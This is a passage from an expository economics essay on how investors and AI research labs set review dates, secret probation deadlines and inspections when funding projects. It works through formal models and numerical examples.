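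Senkov makes the same argument using total surplus, the chance of a finished product multiplied by its value. The funding drops out of the total because the lab gains whatever the investor pays. This treats research spending generously, because money spent on electricity and worn-out chips costs the investor more than it benefits the lab. Counting that difference would mean that cancelling a weak project saves resources. The lab's preferences would stay the same, though, because it does not pay those costs.

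### Profit shares, patience and the final deadline

Developers usually own part of what they make, so Senkov extends the model to a lab that receives a share of the profit, values a dollar of funding at more or less than a dollar, and discounts future money at the same rate as the investor. With these changes, the lab still offers no review date when news of completion is enough to get the project started, and adds one when it isn't. Even a lab that gains only from its share of a success, not from the funding itself, would rather avoid a review that might cut off its last chance.

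Giving the lab a share of the profit can in fact make a review date necessary. If the lab keeps 15% of the $25 million product, the investor's part is worth only $21.25 million, and news of completion no longer persuades it to start. (Anyone using Senkov's general formula for this boundary should multiply by the investor's profit share. The proof prints it as a division, which contradicts the equation just before it.)

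The final deadline has a larger effect. With a deadline in month 24, the lab needs a review date if the product is worth between $21.0 million and $23.1 million. Moving the deadline to month 10 widens that range to $25.8 million to $33.9 million. A missing prototype is much worse news when the deadline is tight, so the investor gains more from learning about it.

With no final deadline, the range disappears. A lab without a prototype is then in the same position as on day one, so an investor that was right to start is also right to continue. Senkov concludes that a developer offers a review date only if the investor faces a hard final deadline and the project is unattractive enough. This result depends on the stage rate staying constant. An investor that became less confident in the idea as failures mounted could have good reason to stop even without a deadline.

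In all these versions, the lab never wants to stop before the investor does. In *Accelerator and Brake*, Chen and Liu (2026) consider an informed party that has a preferred stopping date, because carrying on too long leads to a dead end. This party knows how much a success would be worth to the party doing the work, and it releases this information at most twice. It may disclose something before its preferred date to keep the work going, and something after that date to end it. A lab with a better project waiting for its engineers might likewise volunteer discouraging news that Senkov's lab would hold back.

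Chen and Liu also find that the informed party needs a binding promise only if the other side would otherwise stop before the preferred date. Senkov's lab always wants more funding than the investor would otherwise provide, and it is tempted to break its word. A lab that finishes the $25 million product in month 13 is supposed to say so in month 14, but could collect up to $16 million more by staying silent.

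### Moving the goalposts

Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the Goalposts*, study a similar problem in which the costly input is a worker's effort instead of an investor's money. A principal knows from the start whether a task is easy or difficult, but the worker does not. The principal first discloses enough to make the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is difficult, the principal says so only once the worker has done enough that finishing is worthwhile. The worker then completes a task they would not have started had they known it was difficult.

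Senkov's lab can't open with encouraging news of this kind, because at the start it knows no more than the investor. It can only promise future reports. Bad news in Ely and Szydlowski's model arrives too late to make the worker quit, so it does the principal little harm, whereas in Senkov's model the news that there is no prototype ends the funding. A lab that already had private test results when it sought funding would be closer to Ely and Szydlowski's principal, and the investor would have more reason to be suspicious of its early optimism.

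A period of silence followed by prompt news can also be the best policy when the informed side sets pay. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) let an employer choose both a worker's rewards and the feedback the worker receives. The employer first stays silent while the worker works non-stop, then switches to full transparency, so that the worker stops on reaching the target. Silence produces more effort, but an uninformed worker costs the employer more to motivate. Senkov's lab has no such expense as long as the investor agrees to start.

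A lab can delay news of completion only if it can hide the finished product. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, points out that in Ely and Szydlowski's model, the principal can keep the worker going after the task is complete, and studies the case in which both sides see completion. An investor would soon notice if an AI lab released its finished product to the public, so in Senkov's model such a lab would have no completion news to delay. With a final deadline in month 30, the lab would promise no reports if its product were worth more than $21.9 million, and would have to offer a review date if the product were worth slightly less.

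## Setting the date when the developer writes the reporting terms

A developer needs to offer a review date only when reporting completion promptly would not be enough to get its project funded. It can then either announce a date or publish the probabilities of several possible dates, draw one privately, and report when that date arrives. In Senkov's model, the developer always does better by announcing the date. A short proof follows from writing both sides' payoffs as functions of the date.

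### What each side expects from a given date

Let s be the review date and y the final deadline, both measured in average stage lengths. If stages take ten months on average, a review in month 15 has s = 1.5. The lab reports a finished product immediately, and the investor stops funding at s if there is no prototype.

Senkov (2023), in *Essays in Strategic Information Provision*, a dissertation with a later version of the model, starts from a lab that faces no review and subtracts what the review takes away. Without a review, the lab finishes both stages in time with probability 1 − e^(−y) − y·e^(−y). The review removes the labs that have no prototype at s but would have finished anyway. The chance of having no prototype at s is e^(−s), and such a lab has y − s left for both stages. The chance of getting a product is therefore

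[1 − e^(−y) − y·e^(−y)] − e^(−s)·[1 − e^(−(y−s)) − (y−s)·e^(−(y−s))].

Since e^(−s) times e^(−(y−s)) is just e^(−y), most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of a product = 1 − e^(−s) − s·e^(−y).

The first part, 1 − e^(−s), is the chance that the lab has its prototype by the review. The second, s·e^(−y), is the chance that it passes the review and then runs out of time.

Expected funded time works the same way. Without a review it is 2 − 2e^(−y) − y·e^(−y) stage lengths. Subtracting e^(−s) times the same expression with y − s in place of y gives

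expected funded time = 2(1 − e^(−s)) − s·e^(−y).

The lab wants this number to be as large as possible. The investor gets v if there is a product and pays κv for each stage length of funding, because κ is the cost of an average stage as a share of v. Its expected profit, divided by v, is the first formula minus κ times the second:

investor's profit / v = (1 − 2κ)(1 − e^(−s)) − (1 − κ)·e^(−y)·s.

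A review on day one (s = 0) gives zero profit because the investor never pays anything. Setting s = y gives the profit with no review.

### Why a spread of dates hurts both sides

The second derivative of funded time with respect to s is −2e^(−s), which is always negative. The second derivative of the investor's profit is −(1 − 2κ)e^(−s), which is negative whenever κ is below one half, as it is for every project that an investor would start. Both functions are therefore concave, so a lottery over dates gives each side less than a single review on the average date.

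The curve bends because postponing a review by a month helps only the labs that don't yet have a prototype, and there are fewer of them each month.

The investor wants a somewhat early review, but a lottery can set the date too early even for the investor, when a lab without a prototype still has a good chance of finishing. It can also set the date so late that the investor has spent a long time funding labs that are unlikely to finish.

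If the lab replaces any lottery that the investor would accept with an announcement of the lottery's average date, the lab expects more funding. The investor also expects more profit, so it would accept a somewhat later date. The lab can postpone the review until that extra profit is gone, which brings it still more funding. This second gain exists only because the investor also dislikes the uncertainty.

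The lab can do this with every lottery, so no lottery is its best choice. Senkov's formal proof reaches the same result by deriving a condition that every date in the best lottery would have to meet and showing that only one date can meet it.

The investor can leave at any time, so it must also want to keep paying after day one. It does when the review date is announced. Before the review, an unfinished project becomes steadily more likely to have its prototype, so the investor's prospects improve as it waits. After the review, every lab still receiving money has a prototype.

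### A three-year example

Suppose each stage takes a year on average, the product is worth nothing after three years, and κ is 0.47. If the lab still costs $1 million a month, the product is worth about $25.5 million. The figures below come from putting these numbers into the formulas above and are not Senkov's.

With y = 3, e^(−y) is 0.0498, and the investor's profit as a share of v becomes

0.06·(1 − e^(−s)) − 0.0264·s.

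With no review, s is 3 and the investor expects to lose 0.022v, or about $570,000. The investor would refuse those terms, so the lab has to offer a review date.

The investor's profit is highest where the slope is zero, so e^(−s) = 0.0264/0.06 = 0.44 and s = 0.82. The investor would therefore prefer a review after about ten months, when it would expect to make 0.012v, or about $305,000.

The lab wants the latest date at which the investor still breaks even, which is the larger solution of 0.06·(1 − e^(−s)) = 0.0264·s. Senkov writes the solution with a special function, but it can also be found by repeated substitution on a pocket calculator. With γ = e^y·(1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ), which is 2.274 here, the investor's preferred date is ln γ and the lab's date solves s = γ(1 − e^(−s)). Starting with s = 2 on the right-hand side gives 1.966, then 1.955, then 1.952, and the answer settles at 1.95 years.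 Expected funded time is then 2 × 0.858 − 0.0498 × 1.95, or 1.62 years.

Suppose instead that the lab tosses a coin between two dates, one a year before some average date m and the other a year after it. The average of e^(−(m−1)) and e^(−(m+1)) is 1.543·e^(−m), so the investor's profit becomes

0.06·(1 − 1.543·e^(−m)) − 0.0264·m.

If the lab keeps the average review date at 1.95 years, the investor expects to lose about $118,000 and refuses. The lab has to bring the average forward to 1.45 years, which puts the two possible reviews at 0.45 and 2.45 years. At that average, 1 − 1.543·e^(−m) is 0.640, so expected funded time is 2 × 0.640 − 0.0498 × 1.45, or 1.21 years.

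| Arrangement | Review date, in years | Chance of a product | Expected funding | Investor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor chooses the date | 0.82 | 52% | $13.0m | $305,000 |
| Developer announces the date | 1.95 | 76% | $19.4m | 0 |
| Developer tosses a coin | 0.45 or 2.45 | 57% | $14.5m | 0 |
| No review | None | 80% | $21.0m | −$570,000 (refuses) |

The coin toss costs the lab 0.41 years of funding, or about $4.9 million. An announced review at 1.45 years, the average date under the coin toss, would give the lab 1.46 years of funding instead of 1.21. This difference of 0.25 years is the direct effect of the coin toss. The announced review would also give the investor an expected profit of about $194,000. The lab can reduce that profit to zero by postponing the review to 1.95 years, which adds the other 0.16 years of funding.

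Much of the damage comes from the early date. At 0.45 years, 63% of labs have no prototype, and the investor stops funding all of them. Yet the investor's preferred date is 0.82 years, so it would rather wait if labs kept reporting promptly. When the early date is drawn, both sides would be better off abandoning the rule.

### How much uncertainty is too much

A year either side is a wide spread, so the next table repeats the calculation for narrower spreads, each time moving the average date to the latest one the investor would accept.

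| Distance of each date from the average | Latest acceptable average, in years | Expected funded time, in years | Chance of a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (announced date) | 1.95 | 1.62 | 76% |
| 3 months | 1.94 | 1.61 | 75% |
| 6 months | 1.88 | 1.56 | 73% |
| 9 months | 1.77 | 1.47 | 69% |
| 12 months | 1.45 | 1.21 | 57% |
| 13 months | None | Not funded | 0% |

With a spread of three months either side, the lab loses only about five days of funding. A contract that set the review for "some time in the autumn" would do almost no harm in this model, and scheduling convenience could easily justify it. For small spreads, the loss grows roughly with the square of the spread, so doubling the spread about quadruples the loss.

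If the two possible review dates are more than about 12.3 months either side of their average, no average date gives the investor an expected profit. Even at 12 months, the best average date for the investor yields an expected profit of only about $12,500, while the most it could make from a project like this is $305,000. An investor that insisted on an expected profit of, say, $130,000 would accept an announced review at about 1.64 years but would turn down any coin toss between dates 12 months either side of an average.

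### Who gets the benefit

The developer gets the whole benefit of announcing the date. The investor breaks even under both the announced date and the coin toss, because in each case the developer postpones the review as far as the investor will allow. Announcing the date raises the chance of a product from 57% to 76%. That increase is worth about $4.9 million, all of which goes to the developer as extra funding.

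A lab that announces a firm date and keeps it is doing what suits it best, so an investor should not read the date as a concession. The investor's share depends on how late the date is.

An investor who could write the terms would also choose a single date, 0.82 years in the example. Showing this requires no argument about curves, because a lottery over dates would only mix the best date with worse ones. In this model, it would make no difference whether the investor announced the date or kept it private, because the lab works at the same rate either way.

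Choosing the date is worth 0.012v to the investor, or $305,000, but it costs the lab about $6.5 million in expected funding. Any delay between 0.82 and 1.95 years helps the lab much more than it hurts the investor. If the investor moved its review from 0.82 to 1.5 years, it would give up about $125,000, and the lab would expect another $4.8 million. An investor with some bargaining power might do better to accept a later date in return for something else, such as a larger share of the profit.

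A lab with other money could avoid the review by paying 2.7% of the monthly cost itself. This would lower the investor's κ to 0.457, the point at which prompt news of completion is enough. The lab would then expect about $20.4 million from the investor, compared with $19.4 million with the announced review. A well-funded lab that still agrees to a review date probably has some other reason.

If the lab keeps little of the money it receives, most of the $6.5 million pays for more research. The lab still finishes more products with the later date, but the additional products are worth slightly less than the investor's extra spending.

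### The date depends heavily on the product's value

The announced date of 1.95 years is very sensitive to the product's value. At $26.1 million (κ = 0.46), the lab could delay the review until 2.79 years. At $25 million (κ = 0.48), the investor would insist on 0.94 years. A 4% fall in the product's value therefore brings the announced date forward by almost two years. The investor's own preferred date moves much less, from 1.09 to 0.44 years.

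Hardly anyone can value an unfinished product to within 4%. Suppose the lab announces a review date of 1.95 years, assuming the product is worth $25.5 million, and it turns out to be worth $25 million. The investor then expects to lose about $400,000, which is more than the investor could have made by choosing the date. Anyone judging such a deal should spend more effort on the valuation than on whether the date is certain or random.

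The range of projects that need a review is also narrow, from $24.6 million to $26.2 million with these stage lengths and this deadline. The proof holds for every project in that range, but an investor will rarely know whether a real project falls within it.

### Where the argument holds

A secret date is still worse when the developer receives a share of the profit. The chance of a product, 1 − e^(−s) − s·e^(−y), is concave, like funded time, so randomizing the date lowers both for a developer that cares about both. If the investor receives a share α of the profit, the second derivative of its payoff becomes −(α − 2κ)e^(−s), which is negative for any project the investor would start. Discounting future money at a common rate makes the curves bend more sharply in the same direction.

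The result may not hold if the developer values some months of funding much more than others. Suppose another investor has promised to take over any developer still running in month 24. With an announced date of 1.95 years, the 14% of developers without a prototype lose their funding just before then. Suppose instead that a coin toss sets the date either three months before or three months after 1.94 years. The early date, in month 20, would stop 19% of developers, but the late one would fall after month 24. Only about 9% would miss the takeover, so the developer would prefer the coin toss. The original investor would still break even.

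The proof also relies on the constant stage rate, which makes the chance of having no prototype fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If prototypes in some field nearly always took between 10 and 14 months, that chance would barely change for most of the first year and then drop sharply. The curves could then bend upward over the early dates, and the proof would no longer rule out a lottery.

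Senkov's model also leaves out hidden effort, since the project advances at the same rate for as long as the investor pays. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with hidden effort in which an employer gains about 5.5% by picking the review date at random from two possible dates.

### Why this is not a case against discretionary reporting

Senkov compares a developer's binding promise to report on a named date with a binding promise to report on whatever date it draws. Discretionary reporting involves no promise about timing, so the proof does not show how it compares with either.

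The example shows how much the promise is worth. At 1.95 years, a lab without a prototype could expect another 0.93 years of funding, or $11.2 million, if the investor kept paying. Unless the lab has bound itself to admit that it missed the milestone, it has little reason to do so. An investor that expected no useful reports would treat the lab like one that had promised silence, and with κ at 0.47 the investor would not fund such a lab. An investor that could inspect a prototype could instead refuse further money until it saw one.

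With a secret date, the investor also has to trust the lab to report the drawn date truthfully. If the investor suspects that a lab without a prototype will always claim to have drawn 2.45 years, it will treat the review as if it were set for 2.45 years. It expects to lose about $250,000 with a review at that date, so it would refuse to start.

Orlov and colleagues study a developer that controls the information but cannot bind itself. It does worse than it would under the best binding terms, and can even do worse than if it had no information to disclose. A developer that keeps its reporting dates open may therefore lose more than the difference between a good date and a bad one.

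## Setting the date when effort is hidden and reports cannot be checked

Senkov's result assumes that the lab keeps its promise to report and spends every payment on the project. Green and Taylor drop both assumptions and let the investor write the contract. They arrive at the contract with a guaranteed period and a probation, and the investor can draw the probation's end date in secret.

### A lab that can divert the money

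The project again needs a prototype and then a product. The lab can't prove that it has the prototype, but the investor sees the finished product, which it couldn't see in Senkov's model.

A lab that diverts the funding makes no progress but gets a private benefit of φ per month, which is at most the monthly funding cost, c. The lab has no money of its own, so the investor can withhold a bonus but can't impose a fine.

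The project has no final deadline, and the product is worth the same whenever it arrives, so an investor that ran the lab itself would never stop a project worth starting. An investor that funds a separate lab sets deadlines only to limit diversion.

From here on, the example is again the lab with ten-month stages and a $50 million product, so κ is 0.2. The lab gains $500,000 from each $1 million it diverts. The figures come from putting these numbers into Green and Taylor's formulas.

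### Why a single final deadline fails

Suppose the investor announces only a final deadline and promises the lab $20 million if the product is ready by then. If the lab has no prototype with six months left, it has a 12% chance of finishing both stages in time. That chance falls to 3.7% with three months left and 0.5% with one. The amount the lab could divert shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so at some point it gains more by diverting than by working.

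With this bonus, the lab stops working four and a half months before the deadline. At that point, a lab with a prototype has prospects worth $7.25 million, while a lab without one can still gain $2.25 million by diverting funds. A month's work has roughly a 10% chance of producing a prototype and gaining the lab the $5 million difference, so it is worth about $500,000, the same as diverting a month's funding. After that the difference shrinks, and diverting the funds is worth more than working.

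Doubling the bonus to $40 million would only delay this until 1.6 months before the deadline. Green and Taylor prove that no bonus schedule with an upper limit can prevent it. The investor can't tell a lab that has given up from one that is working on the second stage.

### Why a fixed milestone date invites a false report

One remedy is to hold a review four and a half months before the final deadline and stop funding labs that lack a prototype. This works if the investor can check whether a prototype exists. In an earlier paper, Green and Taylor found that the best contract for a checkable milestone is similar, with a separate deadline for each stage.

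If the investor can't check, a lab without a prototype will claim to have one, because lying brings it another four and a half months of funding to divert, worth $2.25 million, and it would get nothing by being honest.

The investor could offer $2.25 million in severance to any lab that admits it has no prototype. Such a lab would then gain nothing by lying, and the investor would pay $2.25 million instead of $4.5 million. But the severance would end a project that could still succeed. The investor can do better by offering something worth as much to the lab that keeps it working, such as a chance of further funding.

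### Guaranteed funding, then probation

Green and Taylor's contract starts with guaranteed funding up to an announced date, which they call the soft deadline. The lab doesn't have to report anything before then. If it hasn't delivered the product by that date, the investor asks whether it has a prototype.

A lab that says yes gets a fixed further period, D, to finish the product, and funding ends when that period is over. A lab that says no goes on probation, during which the investor ends the project at random at a constant rate, σ. If the lab gets its prototype while on probation, it reports this immediately and gets the same period, D, to finish, however late the prototype arrives.

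The termination rate has a simple formula:

σ = 1/D.

If no prototype arrived, the average probation would last as long as the hard deadline. A lab without a prototype can lie and divert money for D months, which is worth φD. If it tells the truth, its prospects on probation are worth φ/σ, the amount it would get by diverting money until the investor ended the project. The lab has no reason to lie when the two are equal, which requires σ = 1/D. If σ were higher, probation would be worth less than a false claim.

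A lab that has a prototype strictly prefers to report it. In the example, reporting is worth $12.8 million to the lab, compared with $7.8 million for staying silent on probation.

The length of the hard deadline solves

(λD + 2)·e^(−λD) = (1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ).

With κ at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.75 and λD is 1.556. The hard deadline is therefore 15.6 months, and σ is 0.064 per month, or about a 6% chance of termination each month. A longer hard deadline would let more labs turn their prototypes into products, but the investor would also have to lengthen the average probation, and so spend more on labs without a prototype.

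The benefit from diversion, φ, does not appear in this equation. It affects only the soft deadline, S, which solves

(λS + 1)·e^(−λS) = φ·e^(λD)/(λv − c).

This gives 14 months in the example. By then, 41% of labs have delivered the product, 35% have only a prototype and 25% have neither (the figures are rounded). Of the labs that go on probation, 61% get a prototype before the investor ends the project.

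| Value to the lab of $1 million diverted | Guaranteed funding | Chance of a product | Investor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 24.6 months | 91% | $16.7m |
| $500,000 | 14.0 months | 80% | $8.1m |
| $700,000 | 7.4 months | 68% | $2.9m |

(Green and Taylor's profit formula contains a term that they describe as the chance of success. It comes to 76% in the middle row, not 80%, because it also reflects money spent on projects that end halfway.)

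The lab earns a bonus when it finishes the product. In the contract Green and Taylor write out, this bonus falls from $24.8 million to $17.8 million over the guaranteed period. A lab that reports a prototype in month 14 moves to a schedule that starts at $21.0 million and falls to $8.2 million. A lab that finished just before month 14 would like to delay its product to get the higher bonus, but it can't, because the investor sees when the product is finished.

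Diversion also rules out some projects. An investor that ran the lab itself would start any project worth more than $20 million, the average cost of the two stages. With hidden effort and φ at $500,000, the product has to be worth about $38.7 million.

### Drawing the date in secret

The investor can use a spreadsheet to draw the secret end date of the probation. The date is month 14 − 15.6·ln(U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the lab has not reported a prototype by then, the project stops. Half of all draws fall before month 25, and one in ten falls after about month 50.

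The lab knows these odds but not the result. If it learned that the date was month 40, it could divert funding until then, claim a prototype at the last moment and divert for another 15.6 months. If it learned that the date was month 15, it would claim a prototype immediately. In either case the date would in effect be announced, and announcing a date when the milestone cannot be verified invites false reports.

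The lottery's probability distribution also matters. With a constant termination rate, a lab that has survived to month 30 faces the same odds as it did in month 14, so its incentive to work and report honestly doesn't change. If a coin toss chose between two dates instead, the lab would know the later date once the early one had passed, and its incentives would change.

The secret date works without any inspection. The lab behaves well because admitting that it has no prototype is worth as much to it as lying. The soft and hard deadlines are both announced, and only the end of the probation is secret.

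Green and Taylor know of no funder that explicitly sets random deadlines, but they note that many are vague about what happens when a report is late. The US National Science Foundation, for example, reserves the right to withhold payments if a grant holder doesn't meet the reporting requirements. A vague threat resembles probation only if the grant holder believes the risk of losing the money is real and steady.

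### How much the secret date is worth

A fair comparison should also let the investor choose its best announced date. Green and Taylor don't derive that date, but it follows from their equations. The investor would set a final deadline at 31.2 months and a milestone date 2.9 months earlier, and would pay $1.4 million in severance to a lab that admits it has no prototype. The 2.9-month gap equals (1/λ)·ln((1 − κ)/(1 − 2κ)). Senkov's investor would want its review the same length of time before the final deadline.

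| | Best announced milestone date | Secret date |
|---|---|---|
| Lab without a prototype | Funded to month 28.3, then severance | Funded to month 14.0, then about 6% risk a month |
| Time to finish after a last-minute prototype | 2.9 months | 15.6 months |
| Chance of a product | 82% | 80% |
| Developer's expected gain | $15.6m | $14.8m |
| Investor's expected profit | $7.6m | $8.1m |

The investor gains about $0.5 million from the secret date, and the developer loses about $0.8 million. But the developer loses only because the investor also chooses a shorter guarantee. If the investor guaranteed funding for 15.6 months instead of 14, the developer would expect the same $15.6 million as under the announced date, and the investor would still make about $8.1 million. A developer asked to accept a secret date can reasonably ask for a longer guarantee in return.

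The gain comes from how the two contracts treat late prototypes. Under the announced date, a prototype in month 28 leaves the lab about three months to finish the product and roughly a 25% chance of doing so. The investor can't allow more time, because that would also make a false claim more profitable. The time left to finish doesn't shrink during probation, so a lab that survives it has the full 15.6 months and a 79% chance.

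In Senkov's model, the investor's profit curve bends downwards, so a spread of dates lowers the average profit. In Green and Taylor's model, the curve would bend upwards near the end of a steady countdown, because a lab with little time left is almost worthless to the investor. The investor then does better with a lottery between stopping now and restoring a useful amount of time than by letting the remaining time run out.

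Half a million dollars is a modest gain on a $50 million product. Halving what the lab gets from diverted money, perhaps through tighter audits, would add $8.6 million to the investor's profit. An investor that can do either should reduce the lab's gain from diversion first.

The investor must also be able to commit to the secret date. When that date arrives, continuing the probation is still worth an expected $5.3 million to the investor, so it will be tempted to let the date pass. If the lab expects this, the threat behind the probation disappears.

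### Choosing the milestone and the report

Green and Taylor also find that the investor benefits when reporting a prototype takes the lab some effort, such as paperwork. The effort has to be small, and reporting should require it only after the soft deadline. In the example, a report that takes $100,000 worth of the lab's effort raises the investor's expected profit by about $70,000.

This works even though a false report takes as much effort as a true one. Any lab that considers lying would have to spend that effort, so the investor can allow more time after a report. Many honest labs never have to spend it, because they finish the product before the soft deadline.

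The investor does better when the stage before the milestone is moderately harder than the stage after it, because the contract gives the lab more time for the earlier stage. An investor choosing between a milestone slightly before the halfway point and one slightly after it should therefore prefer the later one. The benefit disappears if the earlier stage takes up nearly the whole project.

In the example, the investor's expected profit would fall from $8.1 million to $7.6 million if the lab couldn't see its own progress. The lab would have no milestone to lie about, and it would not learn that it was behind and give up. But the investor could no longer give extra time to the labs that need it.

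### Setbacks and repeated extensions

In Green and Taylor's model, the lab never loses a prototype once it has one, but in many projects a late discovery sends the team back to the beginning. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies a project that is finished once the developer has worked for a fixed period without a setback. Setbacks arrive at random, each one wipes out all progress, and only the developer sees them.

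The developer can again divert money and blame the lost time on setbacks that never happened. But the temptation to delay reporting a real setback is harder to remove. After a real setback, the developer can divert funds for a few months while appearing to make progress, and only then admit the problem.

The best contract gives the developer a time budget and a bonus that is larger the more time is left at completion. Suppose the project needs 12 consecutive months without a setback. If a setback occurs with 20 months left, the developer starts again while the time budget keeps running down. If one occurs with nine months left, the developer can't finish in time, and under a fixed deadline would divert the remaining money.

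The investor instead holds a lottery. If the budget has nine months left and the project needs 12, the investor extends the budget to 12 months with probability 9/12, or 75%, and otherwise cancels the project. The developer's average remaining time is still nine months, so the lottery itself neither rewards nor punishes reporting the setback. If an extended project has another setback, the investor holds another lottery.

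A project can therefore run far past its schedule and still be cancelled, even when both sides behave as the contract intended. When the initial budget covers only the 12 months that the work needs, the chance of running past month 12 can reach about 39%, so an overrun alone does not show that the investor set the date badly.

This lottery takes place after the developer reports a setback. The contract states the odds and both sides learn the result, so nobody has to hide a date. An investor may therefore be able to use random termination without keeping the review date secret.

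Feng and colleagues also consider an investor that can't commit in advance to the odds of granting an extension. If the developer always went back to work after an extension, the investor would always extend, and the developer could then report false setbacks forever. In their solution, the developer sometimes diverts the money after an extension, just often enough that the investor is indifferent between extending and cancelling.

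With a 12-month budget and an average of one setback, this makes the investor's expected profit 37% lower than it would be with binding odds. The investor then does best with an initial budget at least as long as before, because a longer budget makes the project less likely to reach the lottery.

### When the lab would rather hide good news

The investor in Green and Taylor's model worries that labs will overstate their progress. Li instead studies a scientist who is tempted to understate progress, and in that model the best contract has announced dates and no reports.

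At the start, nobody knows whether the project is good. A finding proves that it is. A scientist who is confident of success needs a smaller bonus to keep working, so the scientist has a reason to hide the finding.

In Li's example, each period of work costs the scientist 1, and a good project has a 50% chance of success in each period the scientist works. An investor that could see findings would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success in any of the first three periods, but would cut it to 2 after a finding, which at a 50% chance of success exactly covers the cost of the work. A scientist who hid the finding would keep the 3.68 bonus and expect to gain 0.84 in each period of work.

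If the investor can't see the finding, it has to pay the scientist enough to offset this temptation. Li shows that the investor can do this without asking for reports, by announcing bonuses that depend only on when the success arrives. The bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for success in the first three periods, and 2 in every later period.

The cut in the bonus to 2 then serves as a review. After three periods without a success or a finding, the scientist puts the chance of success in the next period at about 21%. The expected bonus is 0.42, which is less than the cost of 1, so the scientist stops. A scientist with a finding still expects to cover the cost and continues. The investor can therefore tell who has a finding by seeing who is still working.

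An early finding is especially valuable to the scientist, who can use it to earn the high bonuses that remain. This extra reason to work weakens as the third period approaches, so the bonuses rise over the first three periods to make up for it.

Li's scientist, like Green and Taylor's lab, works in secret and can make false claims, but a random end date doesn't benefit Li's investor. The models differ in what a party receives after it stops working. Li's scientist avoids the effort but receives nothing, so the investor can end the relationship by no longer offering bonuses that make the work worthwhile. Green and Taylor's lab keeps benefiting for as long as the funding lasts, so the investor has to be able to cut off the funding.

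The form of payment therefore matters as much as the reporting rule. A funder has a case for random termination when it pays monthly and the developer can divert the money, but not when the developer covers its own costs and is paid only on verified success.

Curello and Sinander also find that an announced date can be useful when the developer would rather stay silent about a breakthrough. In their model, the breakthrough arrives without effort, but the developer prefers the existing arrangement to the one the investor would choose after hearing the news. For example, a manager might hide that a team member has learned a skill that would justify moving that person elsewhere.

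In the simplest case, the investor offers generous terms up to an announced date and much worse terms afterwards, unless the developer has disclosed a breakthrough. In other cases, the terms get worse gradually. At every moment, the rewards for disclosure keep the developer indifferent between revealing a breakthrough and waiting, so it has no reason to delay. The date can be public because the developer can't fake a breakthrough as the date approaches.

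### False claims without diversion, and diversion without false claims

Unverifiable claims don't always require a random date. In *Delegating Learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2020), a manager learns at no cost whether an investment is good, and wants to invest sooner than the company's board does. If the board acted immediately on a report of good news, the manager would make one up.

The board waits after each claim before investing, and the delay gets shorter over time. For example, it might invest five days after good news that arrives today, but four and a half days after good news that arrives tomorrow. A manager who waits another day to learn more therefore postpones the investment by only half a day. The board may also set a fixed date on which it will invest even if it has heard nothing. Escobar and Zhang find that a random schedule helps only if the manager is more patient than the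 board.

Hidden effort doesn't always call for a random date. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, study a project in which the investor can't see effort but both sides can see progress. The investor stops the project when progress falls too far from the target, whatever the date. It stops at a higher level of progress than it would if it could see effort.

This model offers little guidance on whether to announce the review date or keep it secret, because an investor that can watch progress continuously needs no review date. Such an investor also doesn't need to make a long-term commitment, since a series of short contracts works just as well. Progress measured by a lab's private evaluations is far less visible to investors.

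### Which assumptions reverse the answer

| Model | Can the developer gain by not working? | Can it claim false progress? | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senkov | No, the work always continues | No | Announced date |
| Green and Taylor | Yes, by diverting money | Yes | Announced guarantee, then a secret date |
| Green and Taylor, checkable milestone | Yes, by diverting money | No | Announced date for each stage |
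| Feng and colleagues | Yes, by diverting money | Yes, and it can hide setbacks | Announced time budget, then an open lottery |
| Li | Only by saving effort | Yes, but it prefers to hide progress | Bonuses announced by date, no reports |
| Curello and Sinander | No effort needed | No, but it can hide progress | Announced date or gradual decline |
| Escobar and Zhang | No effort needed | Yes | Fixed delays, sometimes with a fixed date |

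Changing who writes the terms does not reverse the answer. Senkov's investor would also choose a single date, but an earlier one. If the developer wrote the contract in Green and Taylor's model and left the investor just breaking even, it would extend the guaranteed funding in the example from 14 months to 43. It would keep the same probation afterwards, with the same 6% monthly risk, because that is still the cheapest way to make its reports believable.

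It does matter who knows the secret date, because a lab that drew its own end date would have the same reason to lie just before it as if the date had been announced.

Hidden effort makes a private review date better only if the developer can both gain from funding it doesn't spend on the project and claim a milestone it hasn't reached. In Green and Taylor's model, the investor goes back to announced dates if the milestone can be checked. As the developer's gain from diverted money falls to zero, the guaranteed funding period grows without limit, and the investor no longer needs a date.

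The two models also differ on the final deadline. Senkov's review date exists because the product loses its value on a known day. Green and Taylor's secret date is useful because the investor can stop the countdown and still allow 15.6 months after a late prototype. If a competitor's launch made the product worthless in month 30, a prototype that arrived in month 25 would have only five useful months left, whatever the contract allowed. Neither model covers a lab that can divert money and misreport its progress while also facing a fixed final deadline.

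## Setting the date when the investor can inspect

Green and Taylor's investor uses a secret termination date because it can't see how the lab spends the money. But many investors can pay auditors to go through the lab's accounts and computer logs, and stop the funding if the lab has been diverting money. These investors have to decide when to send the auditors and whether to warn the lab.

In research cited by Cetemen and colleagues, the best timing for inspections depends on what the developer's effort does. Inspections should be predictable if effort mainly brings breakthroughs, and random if it mainly prevents breakdowns. So although a lab that knows the date can misbehave until just before it, surprise visits are not always the better choice.

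### An inspection that uncovers past neglect

In the model behind this result, the developer either works or neglects the work, and the investor can't see which. The project ends in success if work produces a breakthrough, or in failure if neglect causes a breakdown, such as a security breach. Both sides see either event when it happens.

An inspection has a fixed cost and shows whether the developer has ever neglected the work. If the developer has, the investor stops the funding. At the start, the investor commits to the cheapest inspection policy that keeps the developer working throughout.

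The inspection covers the lab's past work, so a lab can't hide six wasted months by reforming in the final week. This removes the usual argument for a surprise inspection. The decision to announce the date or keep it private then depends on whether neglect makes the project last longer or end sooner.

### Announced dates for finishing something

Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in each month it works, and a breakthrough earns it a $5 million bonus. The project also has a 2% chance each month of ending for an unrelated reason. If the lab diverts the funding instead, it gains $500,000 a month and never has a breakthrough.

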